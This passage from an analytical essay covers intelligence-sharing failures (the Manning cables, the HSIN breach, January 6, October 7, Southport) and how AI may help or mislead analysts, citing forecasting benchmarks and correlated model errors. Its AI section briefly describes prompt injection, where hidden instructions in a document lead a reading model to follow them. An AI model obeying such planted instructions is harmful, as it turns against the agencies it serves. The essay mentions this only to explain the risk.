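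After September 11 the Pentagon set out to share this reporting more widely. Charlie Wisecarver, a former chief technology officer at State, testified that the program began in 2003 and became a database called Net-Centric Diplomacy three years later, according to Courthouse News. The Pentagon and the DNI paid for it. It sat on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for information classified up to secret, which had between 400,000 and 500,000 users in the department.

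The agencies had integrated the data without making anyone responsible for both the records and the readers. The State Department owned the records, and the Pentagon decided who could read them. Deccan Herald, summarizing a Washington Post investigation, reported that the State Department could not assign passwords to individual users or check on the people the Pentagon had authorized. The database also had no way to detect someone downloading huge amounts of data. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) noted that design flaws and confused users had filled it with cables the department never meant to share.

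In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army private and intelligence analyst in Iraq then known as Bradley Manning, downloaded about 250,000 diplomatic cables and copied them onto compact discs. She used a common free program that fetches files automatically. A forensic analyst found that in a single day her user profile made more than 149,000 connections to the server that held the cables, or about 1.7 a second. Her account already had access to the cables, and an official who had studied the firewall logs found no evidence that she had used any tool to get past the firewall.

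### State takes its database back

WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents, began releasing the cables on November 28, 2010. State cut SIPRNet's access to the database that week. SpaceWar's *US State Dept limits military access to its database* quotes the department's spokesman as saying it had "temporarily severed" the connection, but the connection was still closed when Kennedy testified the following March. The database remained available on JWICS, a top-secret network with fewer users, and the automatic deliveries to other agencies continued.

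The withdrawal therefore rebuilt only part of the stovepipe. An agency that had asked for cables about Yemen still got them, but an Army analyst who had not known to ask could no longer search for them on SIPRNet. The database existed for people like that analyst. Nobody has published an example of a threat that went unnoticed because of the cutoff.

Some people in Washington thought State had overreacted. Senator Christopher Bond told The Washington Times (2010) that the answer was "not to share less" but to improve auditing and control. The Markle Foundation's task force on national security gave senators much the same advice. But State's inspector general reported in September 2012 that progress in fixing the weaknesses behind the leak had been "very slow".

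The leak may also have left State with less information to share. Kennedy testified at Manning's sentencing in 2013 that foreign contacts had said they would not be as open as before. "It's impossible to know what someone is not sharing with you," he added, according to the Press Herald. He was a prosecution witness, and the department had never completed a damage assessment. Fuller (2013), writing for Manning's support campaign, pointed out that Kennedy had played down the harm when he spoke to Congress in March 2011. Some loss of candor is easy to believe, since the cables named people who had spoken in confidence, but there is no good evidence of how large it was or how long it lasted.

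### Snowden and Teixeira

Two later leakers had access because they maintained computer systems. One was Edward Snowden, who had worked as a system administrator and whose disclosures in 2013 revealed the telephone-records program. System administrators keep networks running, and they often need wide access to machines whose contents have nothing to do with their work. After the leak, the NSA's director said the agency would cut about 90 percent of its system administrators by automating their jobs.

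In April 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old network technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for posting classified documents, many about the war in Ukraine, in an online chat group. He had access to JWICS, the smaller network on which State had kept its cables after Manning. His supervisors had seen him taking notes on intelligence he did not need and had told him to stop, but he kept his access.

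A count of analysts therefore understates how many people can access pooled data, because it omits the technicians, who are as necessary to a small network as to a large one.

### The Homeland Security Information Network

The Homeland Security Information Network, or HSIN, is the main DHS system for exchanging sensitive but unclassified information. Federal, state, local, foreign and private-sector partners use it to plan security for large events and share details about persons of interest. In 2026 it supported security for the soccer World Cup.

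DiMolfetta (2026), in *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say*, first reported the breach. A DHS spokesperson then confirmed a "cyber incident" in an unclassified "legacy information sharing environment", but did not name the network. The department said it had isolated the affected systems and begun a forensic investigation, that there was no sign of damage to classified networks, and that partners could still use the system.

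Most other details come from unnamed people or leaked documents. Edwards (2026), in *DHS Launches Probe Into HSIN Cyber Incident*, separates the official statement from the sources' accounts. The sources placed the intrusion between late May and early June, and one said the hackers had targeted HSIN servers and a system for collaborating on documents. TechRadar's *Hackers breached DHS after alarms were twice ruled 'false positives'* (2026) describes an internal DHS account of the response. Automated systems and analysts flagged suspicious activity as early as May 15, but analysts twice dismissed the alerts as false positives, and the department did not declare a breach until June 4. Meanwhile, the hackers altered server files, installed backdoors, stole files of login credentials and deleted logs.

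As of mid-July, investigators had not identified the hackers or established whether they had copied any shared information. The deleted logs may make both harder to determine. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the exposure put national security at risk. His judgment is reasonable given what the network holds, but it isn't evidence that anyone took information from it.

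The internal account suggests that analysts missed the breach despite having the evidence, much as happened with the Christmas Day plot. TechRadar suggests that staff cuts at DHS may have weakened its defenses. Nobody has published the number of other alerts the analysts handled in those weeks, so outsiders can't tell whether the two dismissals were careless. Misjudging both alerts would be much harder to excuse if they were the only ones that month than if the analysts saw thousands and had to dismiss nearly all of them.

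### What another reader adds

Each added reader raises the chance that someone notices a connection and the chance that someone leaks. The two do not grow in the same way. Suppose each reader has a 3 percent chance of noticing the link between two reports, and a one-in-a-million chance per year of leaking. If readers act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* readers does something is

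1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance for a single reader.

| Readers | Chance that someone finds the link | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.01% |
| 5,000 | nearly 100% | 0.5% |
| 500,000 | nearly 100% | 39% |

These probabilities are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. The first few hundred readers provide nearly all the benefit, while the risk keeps growing almost in proportion to the number of readers. If the chance of leaking were ten times smaller, half a million readers would still produce a leak in about 5 percent of years.

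The table overstates the performance of small groups in one respect, because it assumes that every reader is equally likely to find the link. In practice, one person may hold the missing information, and nobody knows beforehand who that is. The senators who reviewed the Christmas Day plot thought that officers outside the main counterterrorism teams might have made the connection if they had seen one CIA report in time. Designers of shared systems give access to people with no obvious need for it in the hope of reaching such a person. But for any given cable, most of SIPRNet's half million users would not have had the missing information.

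The size of a leak also depends on how much each reader can copy. If the database had let each user open only 200 cables a day, Manning would have needed 1,250 days to copy 250,000 of them. Such a limit would hardly inconvenience an analyst following one lead and would not reduce the number of readers.

Reducing the number of people with access protects less against hackers than against insiders, because hackers may enter through a flaw in a server without a dishonest user's help. How much one break-in exposes matters more. Agencies that keep their own records and answer each other's searches, as the 9/11 Commission recommended, expose less in a single intrusion than agencies that copy everything into one place. But separate records also mean more systems to defend, and some agencies will defend theirs badly.

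### Allies who hold back

A president cannot order a foreign government to resume sharing intelligence. The United States depends on foreign governments for much of its warning of threats. For example, British intelligence identified the al Qaeda email address to which Najibullah Zazi later wrote.

An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, an online national security publication, describes allies sharing less intelligence with the United States in 2025 and 2026. According to the essay, some partners fear that Washington will leak their intelligence to adversaries, by accident or for political reasons. It cites a 2025 report in which one of Denmark's intelligence services described the United States as a potential security risk. It also says that President Gustavo Petro of Colombia stopped sharing intelligence altogether over American counterdrug policy, and that Britain limited what it shared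 about drug cartels because it doubted that American strikes on suspected smuggling boats were legal.

The British and Colombian disputes were about what the United States did with intelligence, so better protection against leaks would not have settled them. When an ally shares a boat's location with a government that may sink the boat, it takes on some responsibility for the result. The more power a government has to act on intelligence, the more its allies may want to know about its plans before sharing anything. Combining data with the authority to act on it can therefore lead allies to share less.

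The essay argues for closer cooperation but gives no case in which the United States missed something because an ally held back. Its examples of attacks prevented by sharing are two plots, one in Germany and one in Austria, that the CIA said it had helped to stop in 2025. In both cases the United States gave intelligence to an ally, so they support sharing but do not show what the United States loses when its partners stop.

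### Audit logs, access by attribute and searches that hide the record

After the WikiLeaks disclosures, the Defense Department tried to keep its network open while making it harder to abuse. Takai and Ferguson (2011) told senators in their *Joint Statement for the Record* that the department had disabled copying to discs and other removable media on all but about 12 percent of SIPRNet machines. Most of the machines that could still copy reported each attempt as it happened. The restriction would have blocked Manning's method but would not have stopped Teixeira, who copied out intelligence by hand and later photographed printed documents.

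Access by attribute is more ambitious. A smart card identifies the user, and the user's job and organization determine what the system shows. A financial analyst would not see intelligence files, for example, and a newly assigned officer would not have to wait for a password. The main difficulty, which Takai and Ferguson acknowledged, is that a general intelligence analyst "will still need to have access to enormous amounts of data". Manning was an intelligence analyst. A strict rule might have limited her to cables about Iraq and its neighbors, but it would also have hidden any cable from elsewhere that turned out to matter there. In *AUD-IT-12-44-01*, the State Department's inspector general recommended that users see only the cables their duties required. The inspector general's office lists the recommendation as implemented, which shows that the department changed the system but not that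 leaks became less likely.

These rules also rely on people labeling records correctly. In March 2023 a contractor unfamiliar with HSIN accidentally opened its restricted intelligence section to every user of the network while trying to fix a faulty warning banner. The internal inquiry found 12 reports that named Americans but lacked the required mark for personal information (*Mitigation Measure for Preliminary Inquiry No. 2023-03*, published with Wainstein, 2024). One report contained a police officer's home address and details about his family, taken from a social media post.

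The same inquiry is the best available evidence on audit logs, the records a system keeps of who opened what. Investigators could count 1,525 improper views of 439 reports. They could also sort the views by type of user:

| Type of user | Improper views |
|---|---|
| Federal | 437 |
| State and local | 524 |
| Private sector | 518 |
| Non-US citizens | 46 |

The investigators also learned that these visitors could not download or save the reports, and most of the government users could have applied for access anyway. The logs therefore helped show that the harm was probably modest. But the section had been open for eight weeks before staff studying how customers used it noticed the mistake. The department's privacy office concluded that the impact was low, apparently without reading any of the reports.

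Logs are less useful against an opponent who can delete them, as the hackers did in 2026. The Defense Department also hoped that monitoring would deter insiders. Its officials told Congress that awareness of the monitoring "creates deterrence of willful mischief", in answers published by the Federation of American Scientists (2012), but they gave no measurement of the effect. Monitoring did not deter Snowden or Teixeira, though there is no way to count anyone it did deter.

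Live monitoring has a base-rate problem because leakers are rare. Software that wrongly flags one user in 1,000 each day would produce 500 false alarms a day among 500,000 users, and in most years perhaps none of those users is leaking files. Alerts work better when they flag behavior that is very rare among honest users. Hardly any analyst opens 149,000 pages in a day, so that would have been very strong evidence of a leak. Monitoring is probably good at catching bulk copying and poor at catching someone who takes a few documents a week.

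Another approach lets people find out that a record exists without seeing its contents. Kennedy described a website where people with clearances could search for cables by keyword, see the subject line but not the text, and then ask their own agency for the cable. In an alert version, two agencies' computers compare names, and when a name matches, each agency learns only whom to call. An FBI agent on the Cole case who searched for Nawaf al-Hazmi in June 2001 might have learned that the CIA held a cable about him. A thief who stole the index would have had a list of subjects instead of 250,000 documents.

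That protection reduces the benefit. If the index covers only subject lines, a search for a name that appears in the body of a cable finds nothing. A match also tells one agency whom the other is interested in. And the agency that holds the record can still withhold it, as the CIA withheld the message about Khalid al-Mihdhar's visa. Kennedy presented the website as an idea his department was exploring, so in 2011 there were no results to judge it by.

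## Warnings that were shared and not acted on, 2021 and 2023

Sharing intelligence between agencies is useful only if someone believes the warning and acts on it. On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump broke into the United States Capitol while Congress was certifying his election defeat. On October 7, 2023, Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Before both attacks, officials had information describing much of what was coming, and a good deal of it had reached people with the power to prepare.

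### What Washington knew before January 6

Four government bodies held most of the warnings. The FBI collected tips from the public and technology companies. DHS had an intelligence office, which Congress created after September 11 to improve sharing. The Capitol Police, who guard Congress, belong to the legislative branch, so the president's departments cannot give them orders. The city of Washington ran its own fusion center.

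GAO's *Capitol Attack* (2023) found that all ten federal agencies it examined had identified potential threats of violence, and that two of them, the FBI and the Capitol Police, had identified threats they considered credible. A May 2022 GAO audit with the same main title found that seven agencies had seen signs in public sources that extremists could incite violence and five had seen that people planned to come armed, but only two had identified the Capitol or Congress as a target.

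In June 2023 the Senate Homeland Security Committee published emails and reports showing who had received which warnings. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but its account relies on documents that carry dates, so readers can judge most of the warnings themselves.

| Date | Warning | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| December 23 | Postal inspectors see a "high potential" for people to incite civil unrest | FBI, Capitol Police and others |
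| December 26 | Tip that an armed group plans to march into the city and outnumber the police | FBI, which emailed it to the Capitol Police |
| December 28 and 29 | Posts about bringing body armor and marching into the Capitol | Fusion center, which sent them to the FBI, the Capitol Police and others |
| January 1 to 5 | Unusual interest in maps of the tunnels under the Capitol | FBI and Capitol Police |
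| January 2 and 3 | Talk of storming Congress, bringing guns and hanging politicians | DHS intelligence staff, who messaged one another |
| January 3 | Summary of threats, including a video urging people to storm the Capitol | FBI's Washington office, for internal use only |
| January 4 | Summary that mentions "invading the capitol building" | Senior Justice Department officials |
| January 5, evening | Norfolk FBI report of a call to go to Washington "ready for war" | Local police and a Capitol Police officer, but not the Capitol Police chief |

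Donell Harvin, the fusion center's director, was worried enough to contact the head of the national association of fusion centers, who held a call on January 4 for centers around the country. Harvin expected five to seven states to join, but about 300 people did. Senate investigators in 2012 had found little sign of fusion centers uncovering threats. The Washington center's work is a good counterexample, although the center could not order anyone to protect the Capitol.

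Some information did stay within individual agencies. The FBI's Washington office kept its January 3 summary internal, partly because the partners who had supplied much of the material were sensitive about sharing it further. The FBI learned on about January 3 that a group planned to keep an armed force in Virginia, where Washington's gun laws did not apply, but waited until the evening of January 5 to tell other agencies. DHS staff failed to pass on some of what they saw, in at least one case because they assumed the Capitol Police were getting it from someone else.

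The Norfolk report shows that a warning can be delivered and still achieve little. The FBI emailed it to its partners at 7:37 p.m. the day before the attack, with a request not to act on it without consulting the FBI first. Washington's police chief later testified that nobody monitored the mailing list around the clock. FBI director Christopher Wray did not learn of the report until days after the attack.

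### Many weak warnings and no credible one

The FBI's Washington office read these warnings but repeatedly found no credible threat. In its January 3 summary, the office listed talk of an armed encampment on the National Mall, calls to bring guns and a tip that men were "coming for violence", then concluded that nothing suggested anything other than protest protected by the First Amendment. At 10 a.m. on January 6, it noted people in helmets and body armor in the crowd and still reported no credible threats.

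The FBI had already pooled its tips about the certification. On December 27 it created a tag that let agents anywhere in the country mark and find them, and it opened several dozen specific entries before January 6. Jennifer Moore, who ran the Washington office's intelligence division, told investigators that her staff had used the tag to combine the tips into an overall view of the threat. But the FBI issued no written assessment of the overall threat. The Senate committee concluded that officials had dismissed the threats one at a time.

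Dismissing threats one at a time can be a serious mistake, because several weak warnings can together indicate a substantial risk. Suppose officials begin with a 2 percent chance that the crowd will attack the Capitol, and each kind of warning is twice as probable if an attack is coming as if it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 2). One such warning raises the chance to about 4 percent, which few people would call credible. Five independent warnings multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, and raise the chance to about 40 percent. These numbers are invented, and the actual warnings were not fully independent. Many came from the same few websites, and users repeated one another, so copies of the same post should count as one warning.

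Violent posts were also weaker evidence than they look now, since some of the same groups had come to earlier rallies in Washington without attacking the Capitol. An analyst would have wanted to know whether this time was different. On January 4 the FBI received a report from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies online activity, that the volume and intensity of the posts were at a noticeable peak. The same day the FBI's Washington office described the activity as mostly random chatter and predicted a smaller crowd than at earlier rallies.

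Expectations from those rallies also affected the judgment. Trump's supporters and opponents had fought in the streets at earlier demonstrations, so the FBI watched for clashes between them. An FBI email late on January 5 identified the planned march to the Capitol during the certification as a possible flashpoint, but the stated worry was still counterprotesters. The email fits the "poverty of expectations" described in the foreword to Wohlstetter's book.

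The requirement that a threat be "credible" also caused trouble. An agent needs a specific, believable threat to justify some investigative steps against a named person, but a police chief deciding how many officers to deploy needs much less. According to the Senate committee, Moore confused the standard for investigating a tip with the lower standard for sharing it. Roll Call's *Watchdog report pans Capitol Police over Jan. 6 threat sharing* (2023) quotes GAO's finding that the FBI did not process certain referrals from social media companies as its own policies required, and so failed to share critical information with all relevant partners. Harvin used weak evidence better. He acknowledged that there were few credible, specific threats, but thought the "vast amount" of vague ones should have led the Capitol to prepare for the worst case.

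DHS had a different reason to hold back. After critics attacked its intelligence office for collecting too much information about Americans during the racial justice protests of 2020, its analysts became reluctant to report what people wrote online. Some wrongly believed they weren't allowed to report posts they didn't find credible. An earlier false alarm had made them less willing to warn of a real threat, as had happened to Israel's chief of staff in 1973.

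Just Security's *FBI, DHS failed to take Jan. 6 threats seriously, Senate report says* quotes Erik Dahl, who was surprised by "the sheer volume of warnings" in the system. Dahl's work on foiled plots emphasizes precise warnings and receptive officials, and both were missing before January 6. A more precise warning might have overcome the officials' doubts, but they could have put up stronger barriers even without it.

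### What the informants would have added

In December 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general released a review of the FBI's informants and intelligence collection before the January 6 attack (DOJ OIG, 2024). It contains rare evidence of how much a missed step in data integration would have helped. According to WRVO (2024), the review found that the FBI had only a supporting role that day and took "significant and appropriate steps" to prepare, but did not canvass its field offices beforehand for what they and their informants knew. Manes (2024) adds in *Inspector General Report Details FBI Shortcomings Surrounding Jan. 6* that Congress had heard false claims that the canvass took place.

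Twenty-six FBI informants were in Washington on January 6. Lucas (2024), in *MORE THAN TWO DOZEN*, quotes the inspector general's finding that the Washington office did not know this because only four field offices had told it or headquarters that their informants would be there. This was a clear stovepipe inside one agency, of the kind that existed in 2001.

Many of the 26 informants had given the FBI relevant information before the attack. According to the summary reproduced by Townhall, their information was no more specific than what the Washington office already had from tips, other sources and social media. A canvass would therefore have repeated a known warning. That would still have had some value, since an informant may know whether people mean what they post. The finding covers only the informants who traveled to Washington, so it reveals little about what others might have heard.

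### Who was in charge

The most senior Justice Department officials blamed the Capitol Police. Jeffrey Rosen, the acting attorney general, said the risk of violence was "almost common sense" and the Capitol Police should not have needed detailed warnings. His deputy, Richard Donoghue, called the attack a single point of failure. Moore thought a bulletin based on what the agencies knew would have made no difference.

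They have a point about the Capitol Police. An earlier Senate inquiry found that the department's leaders had not trained or equipped officers for such an attack or passed on the intelligence they had, and its later chief, Thomas Manger, acknowledged "systemic deficiencies". But if the danger was common sense, it is hard to see why the FBI and DHS kept telling other agencies that they knew of no credible threat. Steven Sund, the Capitol Police chief at the time, held a planning meeting with federal agencies on January 5. He testified that nobody there, including the FBI, offered intelligence that thousands of people would mount a coordinated attack. A police chief who doubts his own information will probably doubt it more if the FBI says little.

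Defense Department officials thought the Justice Department was in the lead, but Justice Department and FBI officials said nobody was. DHS could have settled this by designating the certification a National Special Security Event, which makes the Secret Service responsible for the security plan and usually leads the FBI and DHS to write a joint threat assessment. Nobody appears to have requested the designation. Secret Service officials told GAO that previous certifications had counted as routine congressional business.

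Donoghue thought that naming a lead agency would have changed little. The Park Police control the monument grounds, the city police the streets and the Capitol Police the Capitol, and he argued that an agency "can't have responsibility if you don't have authority". The inauguration two weeks later weakens his case. It was a designated special event, planning for it had begun in May 2020, and federal agencies wrote a joint threat assessment for it on January 14. The FBI's internal messages also suggest that the designation mattered. On January 2 a senior agent in Washington wrote that his office would draw up a response and staffing plan if the certification became a special event.

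### What Israel knew before October 7

Israeli intelligence had Hamas's plan of attack. *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago* (2023), by Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman of the New York Times, describes a document of about 40 pages that Israeli officials called Jericho Wall. The document gave no date. It called for a rocket barrage, drones to disable the cameras and automated guns along the border, and large numbers of fighters crossing on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider, all of which Hamas did on October 7.

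The document circulated widely among military and intelligence officers, who decided that Hamas could not carry out an attack on that scale. In July 2023 an experienced analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, noticed that Hamas had held a daylong exercise that closely followed the plan and included practice at seizing a kibbutz. She warned in emails that the plan was designed to start a war. A colonel in the army division responsible for Gaza praised her work, called the scenario "totally imaginative" and suggested waiting. Soldiers who watched the border cameras, many of them young women doing military service, said after the attack that they had also reported unusual training and that their superiors had dismissed them.

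The colonel's reply was reasonable in part, because armed groups often write plans they cannot carry out and train even when they do not intend to attack soon. But it rested on a mistaken belief about Hamas. The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that officers had thought Hamas was deterred after the fighting of 2021 and preferred to govern Gaza and improve its economy. They regarded Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, as the greater dangers. The army had prepared for raids at a few points along the fence, but Hamas came through at dozens.

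An analyst who is sure that an enemy is deterred can explain away almost any sign of preparation as bravado or routine training. The 2002 Iraq estimate made the reverse mistake, treating the lack of evidence as proof of concealment. In both cases, analysts weighed the evidence according to what they already believed instead of using it to test that belief.

During the night before the attack, Hamas fighters switched on dozens of Israeli SIM cards in their phones. The heads of the army and of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, consulted other commanders before dawn. They thought an exercise or a false alarm was more likely than an attack, and such cards had been switched on before without an attack following. The Shin Bet sent a small team south, but nobody put the whole border on alert. Worry about exposing intelligence sources was reportedly part of the reason. The same worry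 keeps agencies from sharing information, and here it discouraged commanders from acting on information they already had.

In March 2025 the Shin Bet published a summary of its own inquiry, which found that it had received versions of the Hamas plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not prepared for either as a possible scenario. The inquiry also found that the agency and the army had poorly divided responsibility for warning of such an attack, and that the agency had too few human sources in Gaza. Its director, Ronen Bar, said the agency could have prevented the massacre had it acted differently. The agency also blamed the government's policy of buying quiet, which had let Qatari money reach Gaza. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's supporters rejected that part, and his government voted to dismiss Bar the same month. Both sides had an interest in where the blame fell, and the government resisted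 an independent state commission of inquiry through 2025. In November 2025 a panel of retired officers under Sami Turgeman, a former general, judged some of the army's own investigations inadequate and concluded that the failure had happened despite exceptionally good intelligence.

Some information was poorly shared. The July warning was largely an argument among intelligence and divisional officers, and Bergman and Goldman could not establish whether Netanyahu or other top politicians had seen the plan. Someone less committed to the old assessment might have read the plan differently. But the two agencies most responsible for Gaza both had it, and their leaders talked to each other the night before the attack. Sharing more files between them would probably have changed little, because both agencies started from the same belief when they read them. In the earlier model of pooled evidence,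 the correlation between their errors was close to 1.

Israel had tried to guard against this after the surprise of 1973, when its military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit to argue against the prevailing view. Such a unit is easy to discount because everyone knows its job is to disagree. The Unit 8200 analyst had no such job, and she had new evidence. She needed a way to show it to a commander outside the chain that had already rejected it.

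### Southport and the danger nobody owned

The lesson of the attack in the British town of Southport seems to be the opposite of the lesson of September 11. On July 29, 2024, a teenager murdered three girls at a children's dance class and injured other children and adults. Schools, police, health services and social workers had known for years that he might be violent. The Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report* (2026), by the retired judge Sir Adrian Fulford, refers to him only as AR. Fulford's most important conclusion is that no agency took ownership of the risk AR posed to others.

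The agencies kept passing the case on. In 2019, Lancashire's police considered Prevent, the British program for keeping people out of terrorism, to be in charge once AR had been referred to it. Prevent received three referrals and each time declined to send his case to the panel where agencies meet. Mental health specialists closed the case in 2020 without a structured assessment of the danger he posed to others. Social workers repeatedly moved it to a voluntary family support service, which repeatedly closed it. AR's school asked for a joint assessment after his hockey stick attack at another school, and got no response.

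Telling more agencies about a danger can make action less likely. An agency that knows it is the only one aware of a case might have a 60 percent chance of acting. If five agencies know and each assumes another is handling it, each might have only a 10 percent chance of acting, and the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. These figures are invented, but DHS staff made the same assumption about the Capitol Police in 2021.

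Fulford also found that agencies often shared information poorly and lost it over time, so the inquiry does not show that everyone knew. For example, the first referral to Prevent did not include AR's school browsing history. His next school received his file but did not open it until after the murders.

The clearest missed chance came on March 17, 2022, when AR went missing from home and police found him on a bus with a knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone. Fulford concluded that officers would have arrested AR if the agencies involved had adequately understood his history, and would very probably have searched his home. They would then have found the seeds he had bought to make the poison ricin, and terrorist material on his computer. The officers needed AR's history while they were dealing with him, and someone responsible for keeping it up to date, but not a national system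 for tracking dangerous people.

Many of the people involved also concentrated on the harm AR might suffer, which is usually right for a child, and neglected the harm he might do. Several agencies excused his violence because of his autism. Fulford warned against any general association between autism and violence, but found that AR's autism did increase the risk he posed. A lead agency that shared these views might also have closed the case.

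Counter Terrorism Policing, the national police network, accepted that it had contributed to the collective failure. In *The Southport Inquiry*, a statement to Parliament on April 13, 2026, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood promised a full government response that summer. Better information sharing alone would not determine which agency has to act.

### What failed in each case

People may fail to act on a warning because they don't have it, don't believe it, lack the power or duty to respond, or believe it but are unwilling to act.

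| Case | Main failure | Other failures | Integration that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 6 | Judgment, because officials dismissed weak warnings one at a time | Authority, because nobody led. Data, because some reports came late or stayed internal. Possibly willingness at the Capitol Police | Judgment, through one written assessment, and authority, through a special event designation |
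| October 7 | Judgment, because the agencies shared a wrong belief | Some data did not go up the chain. Responsibility for warning was unclear | Little from any of the three. Separate judgment and a route for dissent would have helped more |
| Southport | Authority, because nobody had clear responsibility | Data, especially in March 2022. Judgment about the danger to others | Authority, through a lead agency, and data, through one history that police could see |

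It is hard to tell whether officials misjudged a warning or were unwilling to act on it, because they rarely write down that they believed a warning and ignored it. If the danger to the Capitol was as obvious as Rosen said, January 6 was mainly a failure of willingness. The documents fit a failure of judgment better. Moore was alarmed enough on the morning of January 5 to tell her staff that the next day could be "a hot mess", but the FBI's messages that night were cautiously optimistic.

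Before January 6, the FBI needed someone to combine its many doubtful tips into one written conclusion, while Israel before October 7 already had a firm shared conclusion and needed someone able to overturn it. The right remedy depends on whether the agencies have failed to form a view or have formed a wrong one, which is much easier to tell afterward.

These cases were also chosen in hindsight. Nobody has published how often analysts warned of an invasion from Gaza when none came, or how many demonstrations in Washington drew similar threats beforehand but passed quietly. Without those counts, no one can say how many false alarms a system more willing to act on warnings would have raised. The FBI could partly answer this by comparing its tagged tips from before January 6 with those it received before the pro-Trump rallies of November and December 2020.

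## What AI changes in joining and judging intelligence

In the cases so far, people did almost all the reading and judging. AI can now take over much of the reading and some of the judging. Dividing integration into six steps helps show which failures AI might prevent. The steps are getting access to records, matching those about the same person, finding the relevant ones, judging what they mean, assigning the case to someone, and acting on it.

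### Access, matching and search

AI lets an office read more of the material available to it, but laws, agencies and allies still decide who may see a record. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, can do a week of the forecaster's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's software read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. An agency with few Amharic speakers would gain a lot from that if it had the documents.

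Matching often depends on an exact shared detail, such as the passport number that could have turned up Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab's visa. A similar detail revealed who had attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models and data, in July 2026. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the discovery to July 20, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already canceled them, and OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same incident.

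A simple comparison of two lists would have found that match. Language models should be more useful where the records share no exact detail, such as when one file has a name and another has a partial description. But they may also join the files of two different people and so attach one person's suspicious record to someone innocent.

AI's advantage is clearest in searching. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed the past activity of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, the review covered 50 petabytes of data, or 50 million gigabytes, and AI flagged material for people to examine. No staff could have read that much. But an outsider would need to know how many incidents the AI missed to judge how well the search worked.

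Smaller tests have measured accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) compares models' labels for humanitarian data with labels that experts had settled on. One version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the experts' label 92.6 percent of the time and an incorrect one 0.9 percent of the time. Mistral Large 3 chose the experts' label 29.6 percent of the time and an incorrect one 44.7 percent of the time, so an agency using it would have had more wrong labels than right ones.

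*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compared a leading model with human experts on a harder task, a data analysis problem that required writing code. The experts still did better on average, and their results varied less. Occasional large errors are a serious drawback in a screening tool, because one of them may occur on a crucial file.

Plotters are rare, so most of the people that better search flags will still be innocent. Better search also does not stop an enemy from planting false reports. Curveball's fabrications would have been as easy to search as true reports. AI adds a new danger called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document so that a model reading it will follow them.

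### How well AI judges

Forecasting contests are some of the best evidence on judgment, because the organizers can score the answers. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI systems, and projected that AI might pass them by mid-2027.

By some measures it happened sooner. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* claimed that the best systems had caught up with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. ForecastBench is the institute's own test. According to Epoch AI, it asks about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so models cannot have memorized the answers. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on September 5 an AI won the Metaculus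 Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

The claim of parity has critics. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, since the same people might do better today with AI's help. Dominus (2026) examined the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets, where forecasters see the market's price before answering. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11, none reliably beat that price, and 442 scored worse than they would have by copying it.

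Intelligence work also differs from these contests because opponents may plant false evidence and analysts may not know what to look for. Forecasters in a 2025 Metaculus tournament predicted whether Discord, a chat company, would announce plans to sell shares to the public by July. Probably nobody was planting false evidence about that, and the forecasters knew from the question what to look for. In August 2001 the FBI had a witness who could have identified Zacarias Moussaoui, but nobody had asked him to.

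Toby Shevlane, a founder of the British forecasting company Mantic, says the most advanced models can now write their own questions about the future, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. He has a product to sell, and his company has worked for the British government. If he is right, this ability may matter more for intelligence than the contest scores.

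Many intelligence questions are conditional, such as how an enemy would respond if a government moved its troops. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* recounts that, about a year before the parity claim, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts interviewed for the piece thought that AI was still behind superforecasters on conditional questions, though they would not guess how it compared with an average smart person.

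AI may be most useful to analysts who keep making their own judgments. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which AI assistance improved people's forecasts even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. The experiment could not show why the assistance helped.

### Models that make the same mistakes

An office that checks one model's conclusion with a second model gains little if both err on the same cases. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make the same errors, using three datasets: 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, 71 models answering 14,042, and 20 models rating how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

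For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took every pair of models and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Pairs among the 71 models did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Pairs among the 349 models did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent at random.

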